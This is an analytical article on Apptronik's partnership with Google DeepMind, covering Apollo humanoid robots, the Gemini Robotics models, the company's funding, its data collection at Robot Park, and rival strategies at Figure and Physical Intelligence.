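# Jeff Cardenas on Apptronik's partnership with Google DeepMind

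## The two companies, the agreement and the March 2025 launch

Apptronik is a company in Austin, Texas, that builds humanoid robots, which are roughly human in size and shape, for workplaces that people already use. Its main product is the robot Apollo. Jeff Cardenas, the chief executive, founded the company in 2016 with Nick Paine, now its chief technology officer, and Luis Sentis, Paine's former doctoral adviser at the University of Texas at Austin. In December 2024 Apptronik agreed to work with the robotics team of Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. Broadly, Apptronik supplies the robot and DeepMind the AI that controls it.

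A robot maker can build its own AI, wait for another company to sell a single model that runs on every maker's robots, or form an alliance with a frontier lab, as Cardenas did. Whether he chose well depends partly on what each company had to offer in 2024 and on what they agreed to.

### Apptronik before the agreement

Apptronik came out of the university's Human Centered Robotics Lab, but its founders' experience with robot hardware goes back to the American space programme. According to NASA's *Humanoid Robots Assist Assembly Lines* (2026), Paine and Sentis joined a team at the Johnson Space Center in 2011 to build Valkyrie, a humanoid for a competition hosted by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Valkyrie did not win. The new company's first job was a NASA contract in 2016 to develop liquid-cooled actuators, the parts that turn commands into movements. Apptronik counts Valkyrie among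 the 15 robots that preceded Apollo, although work on Valkyrie began well before the company existed.

Apollo is 5 feet 8 inches tall, weighs 160 pounds and can carry up to 55 pounds. It can walk on legs or work as a torso on a fixed mount. When Apptronik (2024) announced the DeepMind partnership, it had 150 employees and named two customers, the carmaker Mercedes-Benz and GXO Logistics, which runs warehouses for other companies.

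The word "customers" could overstate how far Mercedes-Benz and GXO had adopted Apollo. ATI, the University of Texas's startup incubator, described the March 2024 agreement with Mercedes-Benz as the robot's first publicly announced commercial deployment. But *Apptronik partners with Google DeepMind to advance humanoid robots with AI* (Demaitre, 2024) reported that both companies were testing Apollo, and GXO has not yet moved far beyond that. *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (Robotics & Automation News, 2026) reports that GXO and Apptronik agreed in November 2026 to expand their trials from 2027. They could deploy up to 1,000 robots over the following four years, depending on whether Apollo meets targets for productivity and safety. When Apptronik went looking for an AI partner in 2024, it therefore had a working robot body and two large firms willing to test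 it, but no robots in routine service at scale.

### What the models do

A foundation model is a large AI model trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. DeepMind's foundation model, Gemini, handles text, images, audio and video, but until recently its output was only digital. DeepMind derived two more kinds of model from Gemini to control robots.

One model is a vision-language-action (VLA) model, which takes camera images and a verbal instruction and outputs robot movements. The other is an embodied reasoning (ER) model, which interprets a physical scene, plans the steps of a task and tracks progress, but leaves the movements to another controller. Meares (2025), in *How we built the new family of Gemini Robotics models*, distinguishes between a robot's need to understand and decide, which is the ER model's part, and its need to act.

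Suppose an Apollo robot is facing a table with a metal bracket, some other parts and a grey bin on it. A worker tells the robot to put the bracket in the bin.

The ER model receives the instruction and the images from the robot's cameras. It locates the bracket and the bin, then breaks the job into steps small enough for the VLA, which are to pick up the bracket and place it in the bin. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), DeepMind's technical report on the second version of the models, describes a more complex request, to pack a suitcase for London. The ER model looks up the traveller's itinerary and the weather forecast before it chooses a rain jacket. Putting the bracket in the bin requires no research, but a request to put it in the correct bin for scrap metal might.

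The first step then goes to the VLA as an ordinary sentence, "pick up the bracket". *Gemini Robotics* (2025) describes the version that DeepMind launched in March 2025, in which the VLA has two parts. The larger part runs in a data centre and responds in under 160 milliseconds. The smaller part, the decoder, runs on the robot's computer and produces a short batch of movements. Going from camera image to movements takes about 250 milliseconds. The robot carries out 50 movements a second, or about a dozen in that time, so it would spend most of its time waiting if they arrived one at a time.

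The cameras meanwhile supply new images, and the cycle repeats. If the bracket slips from the robot's fingers, the next images show it on the table and the VLA outputs a new reach towards it. The ER model checks the same scene to determine whether the step is complete, and it issues the second instruction only when the bracket is in the hand.

Judging when a step is complete is difficult. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, had the current ER model sort video frames into five bands of progress, from just begun to nearly complete, and it chose the right band 57.4 percent of the time. It did much better at finding the moment of a key event, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3 percent accuracy.

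DeepMind has demonstrated a task very like the invented bracket example. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a demonstration in which the newer Apollo 2 robot was told to put a watering can into a green bin on a bottom shelf. The robot walked to a table, picked up the can, took a few steps to the shelves and set the can down in its place.

The arrangement in which the ER model directs and the VLA moves the robot came in with version 1.5. At the launch in March 2025, DeepMind presented the two models more as separate tools. An ER model without a VLA needs another way to control the robot's motors, such as writing code. DeepMind gave the model a set of functions for moving a gripper to a position, opening it and closing it, and the model wrote short programs that called them, looked at the result and wrote more. On a real two-armed robot, this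 worked in 25 percent of trials across three tasks. The model managed some handovers of a banana and some wiping, but failed all nine attempts at folding a dress, mostly because its grasps were not precise enough. Ten worked demonstrations in the prompt raised the average to 65 percent. An ER model by itself could probably put a bracket in a bin some of the time, but work that needs fine control of the hands called for a VLA. This matters for what Apptronik, unlike other firms, got from the launch.

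### The agreement of December 2024

On 19 December 2024, Apptronik announced what it called a strategic partnership with Google DeepMind. According to the press release, Apptronik brought nearly a decade of experience in "human-centered design and hardware engineered for safety and reliability", while DeepMind brought expertise in machine learning, engineering and physics simulation, along with its foundation models, including Gemini. Cardenas said the partnership combined Apptronik's robotics platform with the DeepMind team's "unparalleled AI expertise", and that the two companies were creating "intelligent, versatile and safe robots that will transform industries and improve lives".

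The statement is general and explains little about why a hardware company would want such a partner, beyond DeepMind's skill in AI. The release quotes nobody from DeepMind.

Apptronik also did not say whether either company would pay the other, whether either could work with the other's competitors, who would own the data that Apollo robots record, or how long the agreement would run. It still gave none of these terms when it described the partnership again in February 2026.

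The companies' conduct gives some evidence of whether the agreement was exclusive. Demaitre noted that Apptronik had announced in April 2024 that it was integrating its system with GR00T, a robot foundation model from the chipmaker NVIDIA, so DeepMind's was not the first outside model it had taken up. In January 2026, DeepMind entered a partnership with Boston Dynamics to put Gemini Robotics models on that company's Atlas humanoid. If the 2024 agreement ever bound DeepMind to a single humanoid maker, it had stopped doing so within about a year.

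Such evidence does not settle who owns the data, a question that has become more pressing since Apptronik opened Robot Park, a 90,000-square-foot site in Austin, in July 2026. Abdullahi (2026) reports in *Apptronik Debuts New Apollo 2 Humanoid, Launches 90,000-Square-Foot ‘Robot Park’* that the company collects real-world data there for training humanoids with DeepMind. The right to reuse those recordings is valuable well beyond Apollo.

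The engineers had started work before the announcement. The release pointed readers to a DeepMind video, and The Decoder noted that the video already showed Gemini 2.0, then the newest Gemini model, controlling an Apollo robot.

### The launch of March 2025

DeepMind released its first Gemini Robotics models on 12 March 2025. In the announcement, *Gemini Robotics brings AI into the physical world*, its head of robotics, Carolina Parada (2025), wrote that DeepMind was "partnering with Apptronik" on a new generation of humanoids that would use Gemini 2.0. She called four other robot companies, Agile Robots, Agility Robotics, Boston Dynamics and Enchanted Tools, "trusted testers", and DeepMind offered them the ER model.

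Neither Parada, in her post, nor Meares, in an article for Google's blog three weeks later, used the phrase "launch partner" to describe Apptronik's role in Gemini Robotics. Meares called the company "our partner". That word still distinguished Apptronik from the testers, who had early access to a model that could interpret a scene and plan but would have to connect it to their own controllers. For Apollo, DeepMind's own team had adapted the VLA, the model that produces the movements.

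On 18 March, Apptronik said the two companies had announced their partnership "last week". That fits the date of the launch, but Apptronik had already announced the partnership in a release the previous December.

At this stage, Apollo played only a small part in the new model's training. DeepMind had trained the model mainly on data from ALOHA 2, a research robot with two arms and pincer-like grippers. Over 12 months, people had operated a fleet of these robots remotely and recorded thousands of hours of demonstrations covering thousands of tasks. DeepMind then trained the finished model further on a small amount of data from Apollo, a full-size humanoid with five-fingered hands. The technical report lists this work under "preliminary experiments" and shows Apollo packing a lunch bag.

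Engineers call this post-training, meaning further training of a finished general model on data for one robot or task. DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* later described the first Apollo models, in a footnote, as "post-trained specialists" with little ability beyond variations of the tasks they had trained on. Parada was fairly careful on this point at the launch, writing that the model could "even be specialized" for a body as complex as Apollo's, with real-world tasks as the goal.

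By March 2025, the partnership had given DeepMind a humanoid on which to show that its model could transfer from one kind of robot body to another. Apptronik had gained mostly the prospect of later benefits, along with a place in the announcement that no other robot maker had.

### Google's investments

By then Google was also a shareholder in Apptronik. On 13 February 2025, eight weeks after announcing the agreement with DeepMind, Apptronik announced a funding round of $350 million. Before that, it had raised only $28 million in total.

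Google joined Apptronik's initial $350 million funding round but did not lead it. Apptronik's release, preserved in RoboticsTomorrow's *Apptronik Raises $350 Million to Scale Production of AI-Powered Humanoid Robots* (2025), names two investment firms, B Capital and Capital Factory, as joint leaders "with participation from Google". Apptronik (2025) repeated this in March, when a further $53 million from Mercedes-Benz and others brought the round to $403 million. Sacra, which publishes research on private companies, reports that Google led the round, but Apptronik is the better authority on its own funding. Apptronik also identified Capital Factory's chairman, Gordon Daugherty, as a member of its board and mentioned no board seat for Google.

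A year later, on 11 February 2026, Apptronik (2026) announced a $520 million extension at three times the first round's valuation, with Google among the returning investors. The company put the first part at $415 million, $12 million more than it had previously reported, and did not explain the difference. Sacra guesses that it came from a later closing or revised bookkeeping. Together the two parts exceed $935 million. Apptronik had grown to nearly 300 employees and planned to spend some of the new money on facilities for training robots and collecting data.

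Bloomberg's *Humanoid Firm Apptronik Triples Valuation to Over $5.5 Billion* (2026) lists Google among several investors who led the extension. Apptronik's release named no leader and described all of them as participants, which in this case does not rule out Bloomberg's version.

Apptronik has not presented the investments as part of the deal with DeepMind. The February 2025 release mentions the partnership only in a list of the company's achievements since 2022, alongside work with NASA and NVIDIA. Still, Google now stands to gain if Apollo sells, whichever company's model runs on it. The amount is harder to tell because Apptronik did not give Google's share of the money in any of the three funding announcements.

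## Cardenas's reasons for joining with an AI lab

The December 2024 press release gave little of Cardenas's reasoning, but he has explained it piece by piece in interviews since 2023. He argues, roughly, that a humanoid robot is worth building only if it can do many kinds of work, which requires general AI. In his view, the people best able to build such AI work at places like Google, so a realistic company partners with them. In return, he argues, the robot maker can offer the data its robots produce at work, which the AI needs.

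Cardenas argued for versatile robots and general AI before Apptronik had any agreement with DeepMind. His remarks on data and Google's researchers date from February 2025 onwards, when Google had already invested in his company.

### Why a humanoid has to be versatile

Cardenas likes to compare thousands of robots that each do one thing with one robot that does thousands of things. He explained the economics to podcast host Jacob Goldstein (2025) in *Building a Mass Market Robot*, two months after the agreement. A factory can spend six times the price of an industrial robot on fitting it into the site, only to use it for a single job. A humanoid takes far longer to develop, perhaps a decade, but the maker can spread the development cost over many uses.

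The robot's human shape is supposed to let customers use it without rebuilding their workplaces. In an October 2025 interview, *Designing the “Good Robot”* (Heater, 2025), Cardenas said that customers who must rearrange their work around a robot want it to be 99.99 percent effective first. Many robots therefore never get beyond a trial, which he called "pilot purgatory". A robot that fits into the existing workplace doesn't have to be as effective before customers will accept it.

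A humanoid is more complex than a traditional industrial robot, with 30 to 40 or more motors instead of six or seven. If it does the same job all day, the customer has bought what Cardenas called a "complicated special purpose robot". To avoid that, Apptronik works with each customer to plan the tasks the customer might want done over five years, then works backwards to the first one.

Goldstein raised the good objection that a company could develop a core ability and use it in many simpler types of robot, without building a humanoid. Cardenas conceded that this middle course was possible, then returned to the cost of fitting single-purpose robots into factories.

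His own plans have since strengthened the objection. Apptronik now builds Apollo 2 with either legs or wheels. In mid-2026, Cardenas told the technology podcaster John Koetsier, in *Apptronik CEO on Apollo 3, Robot Park, and Google DeepMind*, that he expected many robots in manufacturing and logistics to have wheels, especially early on. Robots on two legs can fall over, and wheels allow longer battery life. He still thinks legs let a robot do the widest range of work, and he argues that a company that has mastered legs can simplify its robot to wheels, while one that starts with wheels will reach a limit. That may be right, but a robot on wheels is versatile only if its software can cope with new tasks, so the case for Apollo depends more on its AI than on its legs.

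### Why versatility needs general AI

Cardenas called AI "the last piece of the puzzle". Until recently, engineers programmed each of a robot's tasks by hand. He gave Goldstein the example of a robot that takes boxes off a pallet and puts them on a conveyor belt. Making that reliable might take 18 months, and teaching the robot to do the reverse would take another 18. At that rate, no humanoid could become general-purpose on a sensible budget, however good its hardware. With a general model trained on a large body of data, each new task takes less work than the one before.

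When Apptronik unveiled Apollo in August 2023, Cardenas divided the robot's AI into cognitive intelligence, which covers decisions and reasoning, and physical intelligence, which covers balance, walking and hand-eye coordination. In *Meet Apollo, your new humanoid coworker*, Lazzaro (2023) reports his view that a true general-purpose robot would depend partly on multimodal models, which handle images and other inputs as well as text. By early 2024 he was using the term "embodied AI" for AI that perceives and acts in the physical world through a machine. According to Gallaga's *Apptronik Co-Founder Jeff Cardenas, BBA ’08, MSTC ’13, is Building Humanoid Robots*, he valued AI because it let robots work in "unstructured" settings, where conditions keep changing.

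Apptronik had concentrated on hardware. In a 2023 interview with Koetsier, *Apptronik has a totally different approach to building humanoid robots*, Cardenas explained that when the company started, people told it to leave hardware alone and work on AI. He thought there would then be no robots to run the AI on. Apptronik built up from the actuators and electronics, and he regarded intelligence as "software that you can put on top of the robot".

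An alliance with an AI lab makes sense only if the AI is something like a layer on top of the machine, which another company can supply. Cardenas acknowledged in the same interview that some people disagreed and thought full intelligence would need a closer integration of AI and robot, to which he answered "we'll see".

The work with DeepMind has since made his division less clear. DeepMind's VLA now handles hand-eye coordination, which Cardenas had counted as physical intelligence. Control of the legs followed in July 2026 with Gemini Robotics 2. Rogers (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind wants to build an AI brain that can jump between robot bodies* that this model can control a humanoid's whole body, whereas the previous version worked mostly from the waist up. DeepMind now supplies a good part of what Apptronik once regarded as its own speciality. This makes Apptronik more dependent on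 its partner than the picture of software on top of a robot suggests, though it does not show that the alliance was a mistake.

Journalists often call such a model the robot's brain, as Rogers's headline does. Koetsier used the word "brain" in 2023 when he asked how Apptronik was building intelligence into its robots, and Cardenas used the word "intelligence" in his reply. When Cardenas mentioned a "neural network brain" to Goldstein, he meant the human brain.

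### Why work with Google's researchers

Cardenas told Heater that a robot company can either build everything itself or find partners, and that his own philosophy was to "find the others". In 2026 he told Koetsier that Apptronik hoped to become one of the biggest companies in the world, but that the difficulty of the work had humbled it many times. He said it therefore wanted to work with "the best minds in the world", and had found them at Google. He had also told Goldstein that he had dreamed of such a partnership since graduate school, partly because Google had its own history with humanoids.

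Apptronik was used to working with other companies before it joined with DeepMind. For its first five years it had no outside investors and supported itself with contracts to build robots for other organisations. One customer was Sanctuary AI, a humanoid company in Vancouver, for which Apptronik built the first prototype. In 2023 Cardenas suggested that Apollo might one day use Sanctuary's robotic hands. Apptronik would supply the body and a specialist would handle a very hard part, much as in its later partnership with DeepMind.

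This part of his argument depends on Apptronik being unable to hire a comparable team. That was surely true in December 2024, before its large funding rounds. The argument is weaker now that the company has far more money.

Cardenas seems to have left open the possibility of changing course. He told Heater that partnership was important "in the early stages" and that his view would evolve as he learned more. In 2026, when Koetsier asked him about actuators and the supply of parts, he said that vertical integration, meaning control of more of the production in-house, was something Apptronik would "earn more of over time". Because the question was about hardware, his answer is poor evidence of any plan to replace Gemini.

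Cardenas also calls the work with DeepMind "awesome", but chief executives are expected to praise their investors, so the compliment should not count for much. His admissions about the arrangement are more informative, and the most important one concerns data.

### Robot Park and the supply of data

Language models learned from the text on the internet, but there is no comparable stock of data on robot movements. Cardenas called this a chicken-and-egg problem, because robots need data before they can do useful work and companies need robots out working to collect it. His solution was a "data flywheel", in which whichever company has the most robots collecting data will have better models, and better models should make it easier to put more robots to work.

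Much of the data comes from teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely. The operator sees through the robot's cameras on a virtual-reality headset and moves the robot's arms and hands. Teleoperation also tests the hardware. If a person in full control of the robot cannot do a task with it, Cardenas said, the task would be very difficult for an AI model too.

Cardenas said it takes thousands of demonstrations to teach a robot a simple job, such as picking up objects and putting them in a box. That can bring the robot to about 80 percent of a human's pace, and reaching 95 percent takes more. He said variety in the data is "almost more important" than further examples of the same task, because a robot that has learned many skills gets better at each of them. If so, a company that can record a wide range of work has an advantage over one with a single large customer.

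Robot Park is Apptronik's attempt to collect this kind of data in quantity. *Welcome to Robot Park*, Apptronik's press release of 30 June 2026, describes how Apollo 2 robots there practise customers' tasks in logistics, manufacturing and retail. *Apptronik turns robot simulations into reality* (Jones, 2026) gives examples such as sorting tools, packing items together and moving boxes around shelves. Apptronik records the robots both when an operator controls them and when they work autonomously. Google DeepMind uses the recordings to train Gemini Robotics, and the improved models are returned to the robots, which produce more data as they work. Cardenas calls this a "continuous learning loop". Apptronik also collects data this way at DeepMind and at Mercedes-Benz and GXO sites.

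Jones reports that the previous site could hold only about ten robots at a time, and that Apptronik spokesperson Liz Clinkenbeard expected "hundreds" at the new site, Robot Park. Cardenas told Sriram, who covered the opening for Reuters, that Apptronik had built "hundreds" of Apollo 2 robots, but declined to say how many it had deployed. He also told Sriram that, besides its robot factory, Apptronik has "a factory that produces data".

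A simulated robot can practise all day and never wears out, but Jones points to ageing hardware and a foot slipping on the floor as things that simulations miss. Cardenas's reason for using real robots was that Apptronik could "capture that physical nuance" and adapt quickly. Apptronik still uses simulation to design hardware and develop algorithms. Cardenas told Goldstein that videos of people at work might also provide training data.

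Robot Park differs in one respect from the flywheel Cardenas described in February 2025, which was to collect data from robots out in the world. He expected then to start selling Apollo in 2026, but by June 2026 he was telling Sriram that pilots would continue through the year, with production versions in 2027 and beyond. He described Apollo 2 to Koetsier as a prototype for pilots and data collection, and Apollo 3 as the product. For now, many of the robots that supply the data are doing practice work at Apptronik's expense. That is a sensible way to start if the robots are not yet good enough to sell, but it costs money, whereas a fleet of working robots would bring in revenue. Apptronik's release gives no figure for the hours recorded or for how much the robots improve in each cycle.

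Koetsier raised a further drawback when he asked whether Apptronik's data might end up helping its competitors. Cardenas did not deny it. He said Google had been honest from the beginning that its model would go to many partners, though he liked to think that Apptronik had a "special relationship" with Google. This was awkward to concede about an investor, and it is more persuasive than his praise. Apptronik is giving up some exclusive use of its data in exchange for a better model, and Cardenas is betting that the model is worth more.

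### Safety and the three phases of deployment

Cardenas told Heater that he expects humanoids to spread in three phases. They would start in factories and warehouses, then move into healthcare, hospitality and retail, and finally into homes and assistive care. Factories and warehouses come first because companies can keep the robots apart from people there while the industry works towards standards for sharing a space. The final phase is his personal goal. Both his grandfathers lived into their nineties and came to depend on other people, and he thought a robot could have spared them some of the indignity.

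The order depends on how much harm a mistake could do. A robot that drops a box in a factory does little harm. Among toddlers and grandparents, Cardenas said, even 99.99 percent safety would be "tough" once there were many robots. He admitted he did not think "we have all the answers yet" on safety in the home. Nick Paine, his co-founder, told NASA that homes and other places where people have less training would take more time.

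Cardenas has been less consistent about dates. In February 2025 he thought home robots would be viable in about three years. That September he told Investment Reports (2025) that robots for personal use were likely five to ten years away.

Outsiders can partly check whether Apptronik keeps its commitment to the order of deployment. They can see which industries use Apollo, and customers can say whether their staff work beside it. If Apptronik sold robots for homes while Cardenas still considered the safety problem unsolved, it would be departing from his plan. Robots practising retail tasks inside Robot Park are consistent with the plan because no shoppers are there.

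Apptronik's statement about its wheeled robot can also be checked. The company says it designed the wheeled base to conform with existing safety standards for industrial mobile robots, and although this doesn't certify that the machine complies, an assessor can test it against those standards. The legged version can't yet be tested this way, because Jones reports that the industry has yet to settle on adequate standards for two-legged robots that work alongside people. Apptronik nevertheless said in December 2024 that it had designed Apollo to "operate safely in industrial spaces alongside humans". Cardenas's later plan to keep the robots apart from people at first is more cautious and easier to believe.

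Cardenas's statements about DeepMind and safety are general assurances. When Investment Reports asked about robots in elderly care, he replied that Apptronik was working closely with partners like DeepMind to make its models and hardware "safe, secure, and reliable". He named no test that a robot would have to pass and did not say which company would decide. He has called the two companies "mission-aligned", telling Koetsier that both want robots to be "a positive thing for humanity". He may well mean it, since Gallaga reports that even before the partnership he wanted to work to keep the technology on an ethical course rather than sit on the sidelines. But almost anything either company did would fit a shared wish to do good.

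Apollo 3 may provide a better test. Cardenas told Koetsier that the robot's approach to safety would be "unique" and would include "safe perception", presumably sensing reliable enough to protect people nearby. He gave no specification, but once the robot is on sale, customers and safety assessors will be able to test how well it detects a person in its path.

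## The alternatives: building the AI in-house, or one model for every robot

On 4 February 2025, nine days before Apptronik announced that Google had invested in it, the California humanoid maker Figure ended its alliance with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Brett Adcock, who runs Figure, thinks a robot company must build its own AI. Google and the startup Physical Intelligence hold nearly the opposite view, that one model should control robots from many makers. Cardenas's position is somewhere between these views, and he has to answer both.

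### Figure's break with OpenAI

Figure's partnership with OpenAI began much as Apptronik's did with DeepMind. OpenAI invested in Figure's $675 million funding round in early 2024, and Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI would build specialised AI models for Figure's humanoids. The Figure 02 robot used OpenAI's models for speech and vision.

Adcock's first public reasons for leaving were technical. In The Decoder's *Robotics startup Figure AI drops OpenAI* (2025), he argued that "you have to vertically integrate robot AI", meaning that a robot's maker should also make its AI. "We can't outsource AI for the same reason we can't outsource our hardware," he said. He said language models were "getting smarter yet more commoditized" and had become the smallest part of Figure's problem. The hard part, in his view, was designing models that could control a robot's movements at a high rate.

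This counts against Apptronik less than it might seem to, because DeepMind supplies the part that Adcock considered hardest. Its VLA produces the robot's movements, whereas OpenAI supplied Figure with language and vision. But if producing the movements matters most, it is also the riskiest part to leave to another company.

Adcock was blunter in the spring of 2026. In Sourcery's *Brett Adcock, CEO of Figure*, he said his team, whose background was in robot learning, had been "running circles around OpenAI". He had also noticed OpenAI's growing interest in robotics. OpenAI had closed its robotics division in 2020 but was rebuilding it by the time of the break, with plans for hardware. Adcock had reason to worry, because such a partner could watch how Figure solved its problems and then compete with it.

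His best argument is that a company that buys its AI is at the "mercy of some vendor" and may not understand a fault in the code well enough to fix it. By Adcock's account, a small batch of Figure's robots ran at BMW every day for six months in 2025. Figure then reworked its approach to the software and produced Helix 2, the second generation of its in-house model, without needing another company's agreement.

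Figure has grown quickly since the break. Its first robot ran for about an hour before a fault, and its second for about a day. Sourcery reports that faults across the whole fleet of Figure 3 robots now occur weekly. TBPN Digest (2026), which summarises interviews from a technology talk show, reports that Figure was producing a new Figure 3 every three hours in February 2026. Investors valued the company at $39 billion in September 2025, about seven times Apptronik's valuation the following February.

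Most of the operating figures come from Adcock and warrant caution, because Del Rey (2025) questioned in Fortune how Figure had portrayed its work at BMW. Adcock told Sourcery that he could place many robots with commercial customers "if they were already ready", so in-house AI hasn't yet given Figure a finished product either.

Building the AI in-house is also expensive. Figure planned to spend at least $100 million on data in 2026, on top of hundreds of millions already spent on computing for training, according to TBPN Digest. Tesla, which is also building both the body and the AI for its Optimus humanoid, can spread such costs over its car business and reuse its work on self-driving. Sacra considers Tesla the most serious threat to Figure, despite production setbacks. Apptronik, which had raised $28 million by the end of 2024, could not have followed either company. According to The Edge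 Malaysia's *Google introduces new AI models for rapidly growing robotics industry* (2025), published when Gemini Robotics came out, outside models can save startups short of cash both money and time.

### Google's many partners

Google's plan depends on robot makers accepting that trade. In The Decoder's *Google Deepmind taps Boston Dynamics' former CTO*, DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, called the idea "a bit like an Android play", referring to the operating system that Google supplies to many phone manufacturers. He said he wanted a system that worked "almost out-of-the-box across any body configuration". In The Next Web's *Google DeepMind’s Gemini Robotics 2 controls whole humanoids* (2026), Parada described it as an "intelligence layer that can be used by every robot".

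The case for one shared model is that much of what a robot has to learn is the same whatever its body. Any machine that tidies a shelf has to recognise the objects and understand the instruction. If one lab does that work and adapts the result to each body, robot makers don't have to repeat it. Parada wrote in July 2026 that the smallest of DeepMind's new models, which runs on the robot without an internet connection, could typically adapt to an unfamiliar two-armed robot with fewer than 200 examples.

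DeepMind named four trusted testers in March 2025 and had more than 100 by July 2026. Two of the original four, Boston Dynamics and Agile Robots, have since become DeepMind partners.

DeepMind's January 2026 agreement with Boston Dynamics put Gemini Robotics on the Atlas humanoid, starting with work in the car industry. Alberto Rodriguez, who directs the robot's behaviour, said the company needed a partner to develop VLAs and nobody was better suited than DeepMind, a reason Cardenas might also have given. The agreement is good support for Cardenas because Boston Dynamics has long experience with robots and a wealthy majority owner, the carmaker Hyundai. An alliance with a lab evidently appeals to more than small companies with no alternative.

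It also gives Apptronik a strong rival for DeepMind's attention. Crowe (2026) reports in *Boston Dynamics, Google reunite on next-gen Atlas humanoid* that every Atlas due in 2026 would go either to DeepMind or to a Hyundai training centre, which would use data from Hyundai's factories. Hyundai aims to be able to make up to 30,000 humanoids a year by 2028.

Agile Robots, a Munich company, signed its agreement with Google DeepMind in March 2026. The company says it has installed more than 20,000 robotics systems and expects an "AI flywheel" much like the one Cardenas wants for Apollo (Agile Robots, 2026). The partnership covers Agile's humanoid as well as its other machines (Wessling and Demaitre, 2026).

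Sacra's *Google Shadow Robotics Partnership* describes Apollo as Google's "exclusive humanoid platform" for Gemini Robotics. That is wrong, because Atlas and one of Agile's robots are also humanoids. The analysis mentions Apptronik's February 2026 funding, so the claim was out of date when Sacra made it. Apollo had a head start over the testers' robots in 2025, but by July 2026 Parada was thanking Apptronik, Boston Dynamics and Agile Robots together as "our partners".

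### Why Physical Intelligence builds no robot

Karol Hausman's company, Physical Intelligence, makes foundation models for other people's robots and doesn't sell a humanoid of its own. In Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task*, a podcast from late 2025, he said that robotics had always been "bottlenecked on intelligence". More than a decade ago, robots could clean an entire house if a person operated them remotely, so he argued that the hardware was already capable and lacked only the intelligence to direct it.

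The interviewer, Sonya Huang, suggested that better hands might have made new tasks possible, such as peeling and dicing an onion. Hausman agreed that hands had improved a lot but thought a robot with simple grippers could have chopped vegetables years ago if it had been intelligent enough. More complex hardware might eventually let a robot do more, but it would not remove the bottleneck in intelligence.

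Hausman also expects robots at work to become the largest source of training data, at a cost he called "basically negative" because the robots would earn money as they recorded. A model that runs on many makers' robots could learn from all of them, while Helix runs only on Figure's. Physical Intelligence had put its first robots into commercial use about two months before the interview, after expecting that to take around five years. Hausman's colleague Tobi Springenberg warned that many applications could still go wrong in many uncommon ways.

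Hausman and Adcock therefore agree that intelligence is the hard part. But Adcock thinks one company needs to own both the AI and the body, while Hausman thinks a company that also builds the body will make less progress on the AI.

### Whether Apollo's data helps other makers

When Koetsier asked in mid-2026 whether Apptronik's data might help its competitors, Cardenas conceded that Google's model would go to many partners. He said Google had never hidden its ambition to build "the Android for robotics". He hoped Apptronik had a "special relationship" with Google, but added only that "we'll see how that evolves".

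Cardenas made clear that competitors will get the model, but he did not say how much Apollo's recordings contribute to it or whether Apptronik can hold any of them back. He also did not say what is special about the relationship. He mentioned neither earlier access to new models nor more of DeepMind's time to adapt them to Apollo, though either would help Apptronik a good deal.

Some sharing seems likely, given how DeepMind trains its models. Google DeepMind (2025) says Gemini Robotics 1.5 "learns across embodiments", so that experience on one type of robot speeds up learning on another. If this works well, DeepMind has good reason to pool its partners' data.

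Adcock is more doubtful about borrowed data. According to TBPN Digest, he thinks training data must match what Figure's models observe and the actions they can take, which rules out generic recordings of people. If the same is true of Gemini, Apptronik has little reason to worry that its recordings will help Atlas. But Atlas's recordings won't help Apollo much either, so a shared model loses much of its appeal. If data does transfer well between robots, Apptronik gives away more but also receives more.

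Apptronik could easily gain more from a shared model than it contributes. It collects its data from a fleet of prototypes, while Hyundai has whole factories to record and Agile has thousands of installations, though many may produce little data useful for a humanoid. But a model that improves every partner's robot equally would make Apollo better without putting it ahead of Atlas.

### What Apptronik could do if the terms changed

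If Google raised its price or gave its newest models to Boston Dynamics first, Apptronik could turn to another outside model. It announced work with NVIDIA's GR00T in 2024, and Physical Intelligence has released models openly. A new model would need post-training on Apollo, however. Apptronik could use the recordings made at Robot Park for this if it has the right to reuse them with other models. Otherwise, it would have to collect much of that data again.

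Boston Dynamics has hedged somewhat better, at least in public. Crowe noted that the company was already working on AI with the Toyota Research Institute and the Robotics and AI Institute, but thought the DeepMind agreement might change those relationships.

Apptronik could also build its own model. It has raised more than $935 million, so it could afford to begin, but matching Figure's 2026 data budget would cost more than a tenth of that. It would also be trying to catch up with DeepMind, which improves its models quickly. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced the lab's latest VLA on 10 November, less than four months after the previous one.

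Cardenas did not mention an in-house model to Koetsier. When Koetsier asked about parts and suppliers, Cardenas said that as Apptronik matured it would be "smarter about which battles to pick" and would "control more of our destiny". That is a plan for hardware, though it could extend to AI one day.

Google owns shares in Apptronik, which gives it some reason to treat the company well, but with three partners building humanoids it can risk disappointing one of them. Adcock's other fear, that the lab will become a competitor, is harder to dismiss than it was in 2024. In November 2025 DeepMind hired Aaron Saunders, formerly chief technology officer of Boston Dynamics, as its vice president of hardware engineering. Google still makes the software and not the robots, as The Next Web observes, and one appointment is weak evidence that this will change. But the Android comparison is only partly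 reassuring, because Google sells its own phones alongside those of the manufacturers it supplies.

### Where a lasting advantage could come from

If Google supplies much the same model to every partner, Apptronik can't rely on that model to set it apart. Cardenas mostly points to the company's hardware. He told Koetsier that Apptronik had gone through nearly 80 iterations of electric actuators, including rotary, linear and liquid-cooled types, and that it had "one of the best actuation teams in the world". Koetsier guessed that actuators make up about half the cost of a humanoid's components. If that is roughly right, a cheaper and more durable actuator could substantially lower what customers pay.

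Eighty iterations show long experience, but Cardenas did not compare Apptronik's actuators with a competitor's on cost, efficiency or working life. Actuators also aren't the only part of a robot's body that matters. When DeepMind had Apollo 2 tie knots and seal a ziplock bag, the robot used a SharpaWave hand, made by another company.

Hausman would say that such hardware is already good enough. His example of the remotely operated house-cleaner is persuasive evidence of what robots can do, but much less persuasive evidence that they can do it cheaply every day for years. Warehouse operators care about that as much as about intelligence. Hausman's success might help Cardenas, because once any maker can obtain a capable model, customers will have more reason to compare robots on price and reliability. Adcock's remark about commoditised language models supports this, if robot models eventually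 become commodities too.

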